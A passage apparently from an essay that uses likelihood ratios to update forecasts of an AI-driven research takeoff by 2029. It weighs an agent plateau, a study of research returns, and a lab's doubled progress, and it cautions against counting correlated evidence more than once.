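| A new study puts historical r at 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 12% | 5% |
| A laboratory's progress doubles, apparently because of AI | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 45% | 22% |
| All three | | | 1.7 | 29% | 13% |

The plateau barely changes the forecast because nearly every agent's progress slows on a single task, whether or not its successors will cause a takeoff. It would deserve more weight if several generations of models stalled at the same point.

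The study of r matters more, but its likelihood ratio is still fairly close to 1. Existing estimates of r disagree so much that a study could easily find 0.6 even if the true value were above 1. Progress could also triple with a low r, through a large first jump or faster growth in compute. A study that found an r of 1.5 might have the opposite effect. If the two likelihoods were swapped, the experts' forecast would rise from 20 percent to 31 percent.

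The laboratory result has the largest effect because it measures nearly the same thing as the forecast. A company whose progress has already doubled needs only another 50 percent increase to reach a threefold speed-up. The size of the update depends mostly on how often such a doubling would occur without a takeoff. For example, OpenAI's progress seems to have doubled in 2024 because of reasoning models, before coding agents could have helped much. If the chance of a doubling without a takeoff is 0.35 instead of 0.15, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4 and the experts' probability rises only from 20 to 26 percent.

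Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic's staff polls, its code output and METR's review all describe the same company in the same months, so a forecaster who multiplied a separate ratio for each would count much of the same information several times.

The ratios also depend on what the forecaster means by a fast takeoff. If it means that progress would keep accelerating with human labour and chips held fixed, Anthropic's doubling is less informative and might have a ratio of only 1.5, because the company's staff and compute were still growing. Historical returns matter more, so an r of 0.6 might have a ratio of 0.3. With the plateau's ratio unchanged and the same starting point of 20 percent, the three pieces of evidence would lower the chance of this kind of takeoff to 9 percent, even though they raise the chance of a threefold speed-up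 by 2029 to 29 percent.
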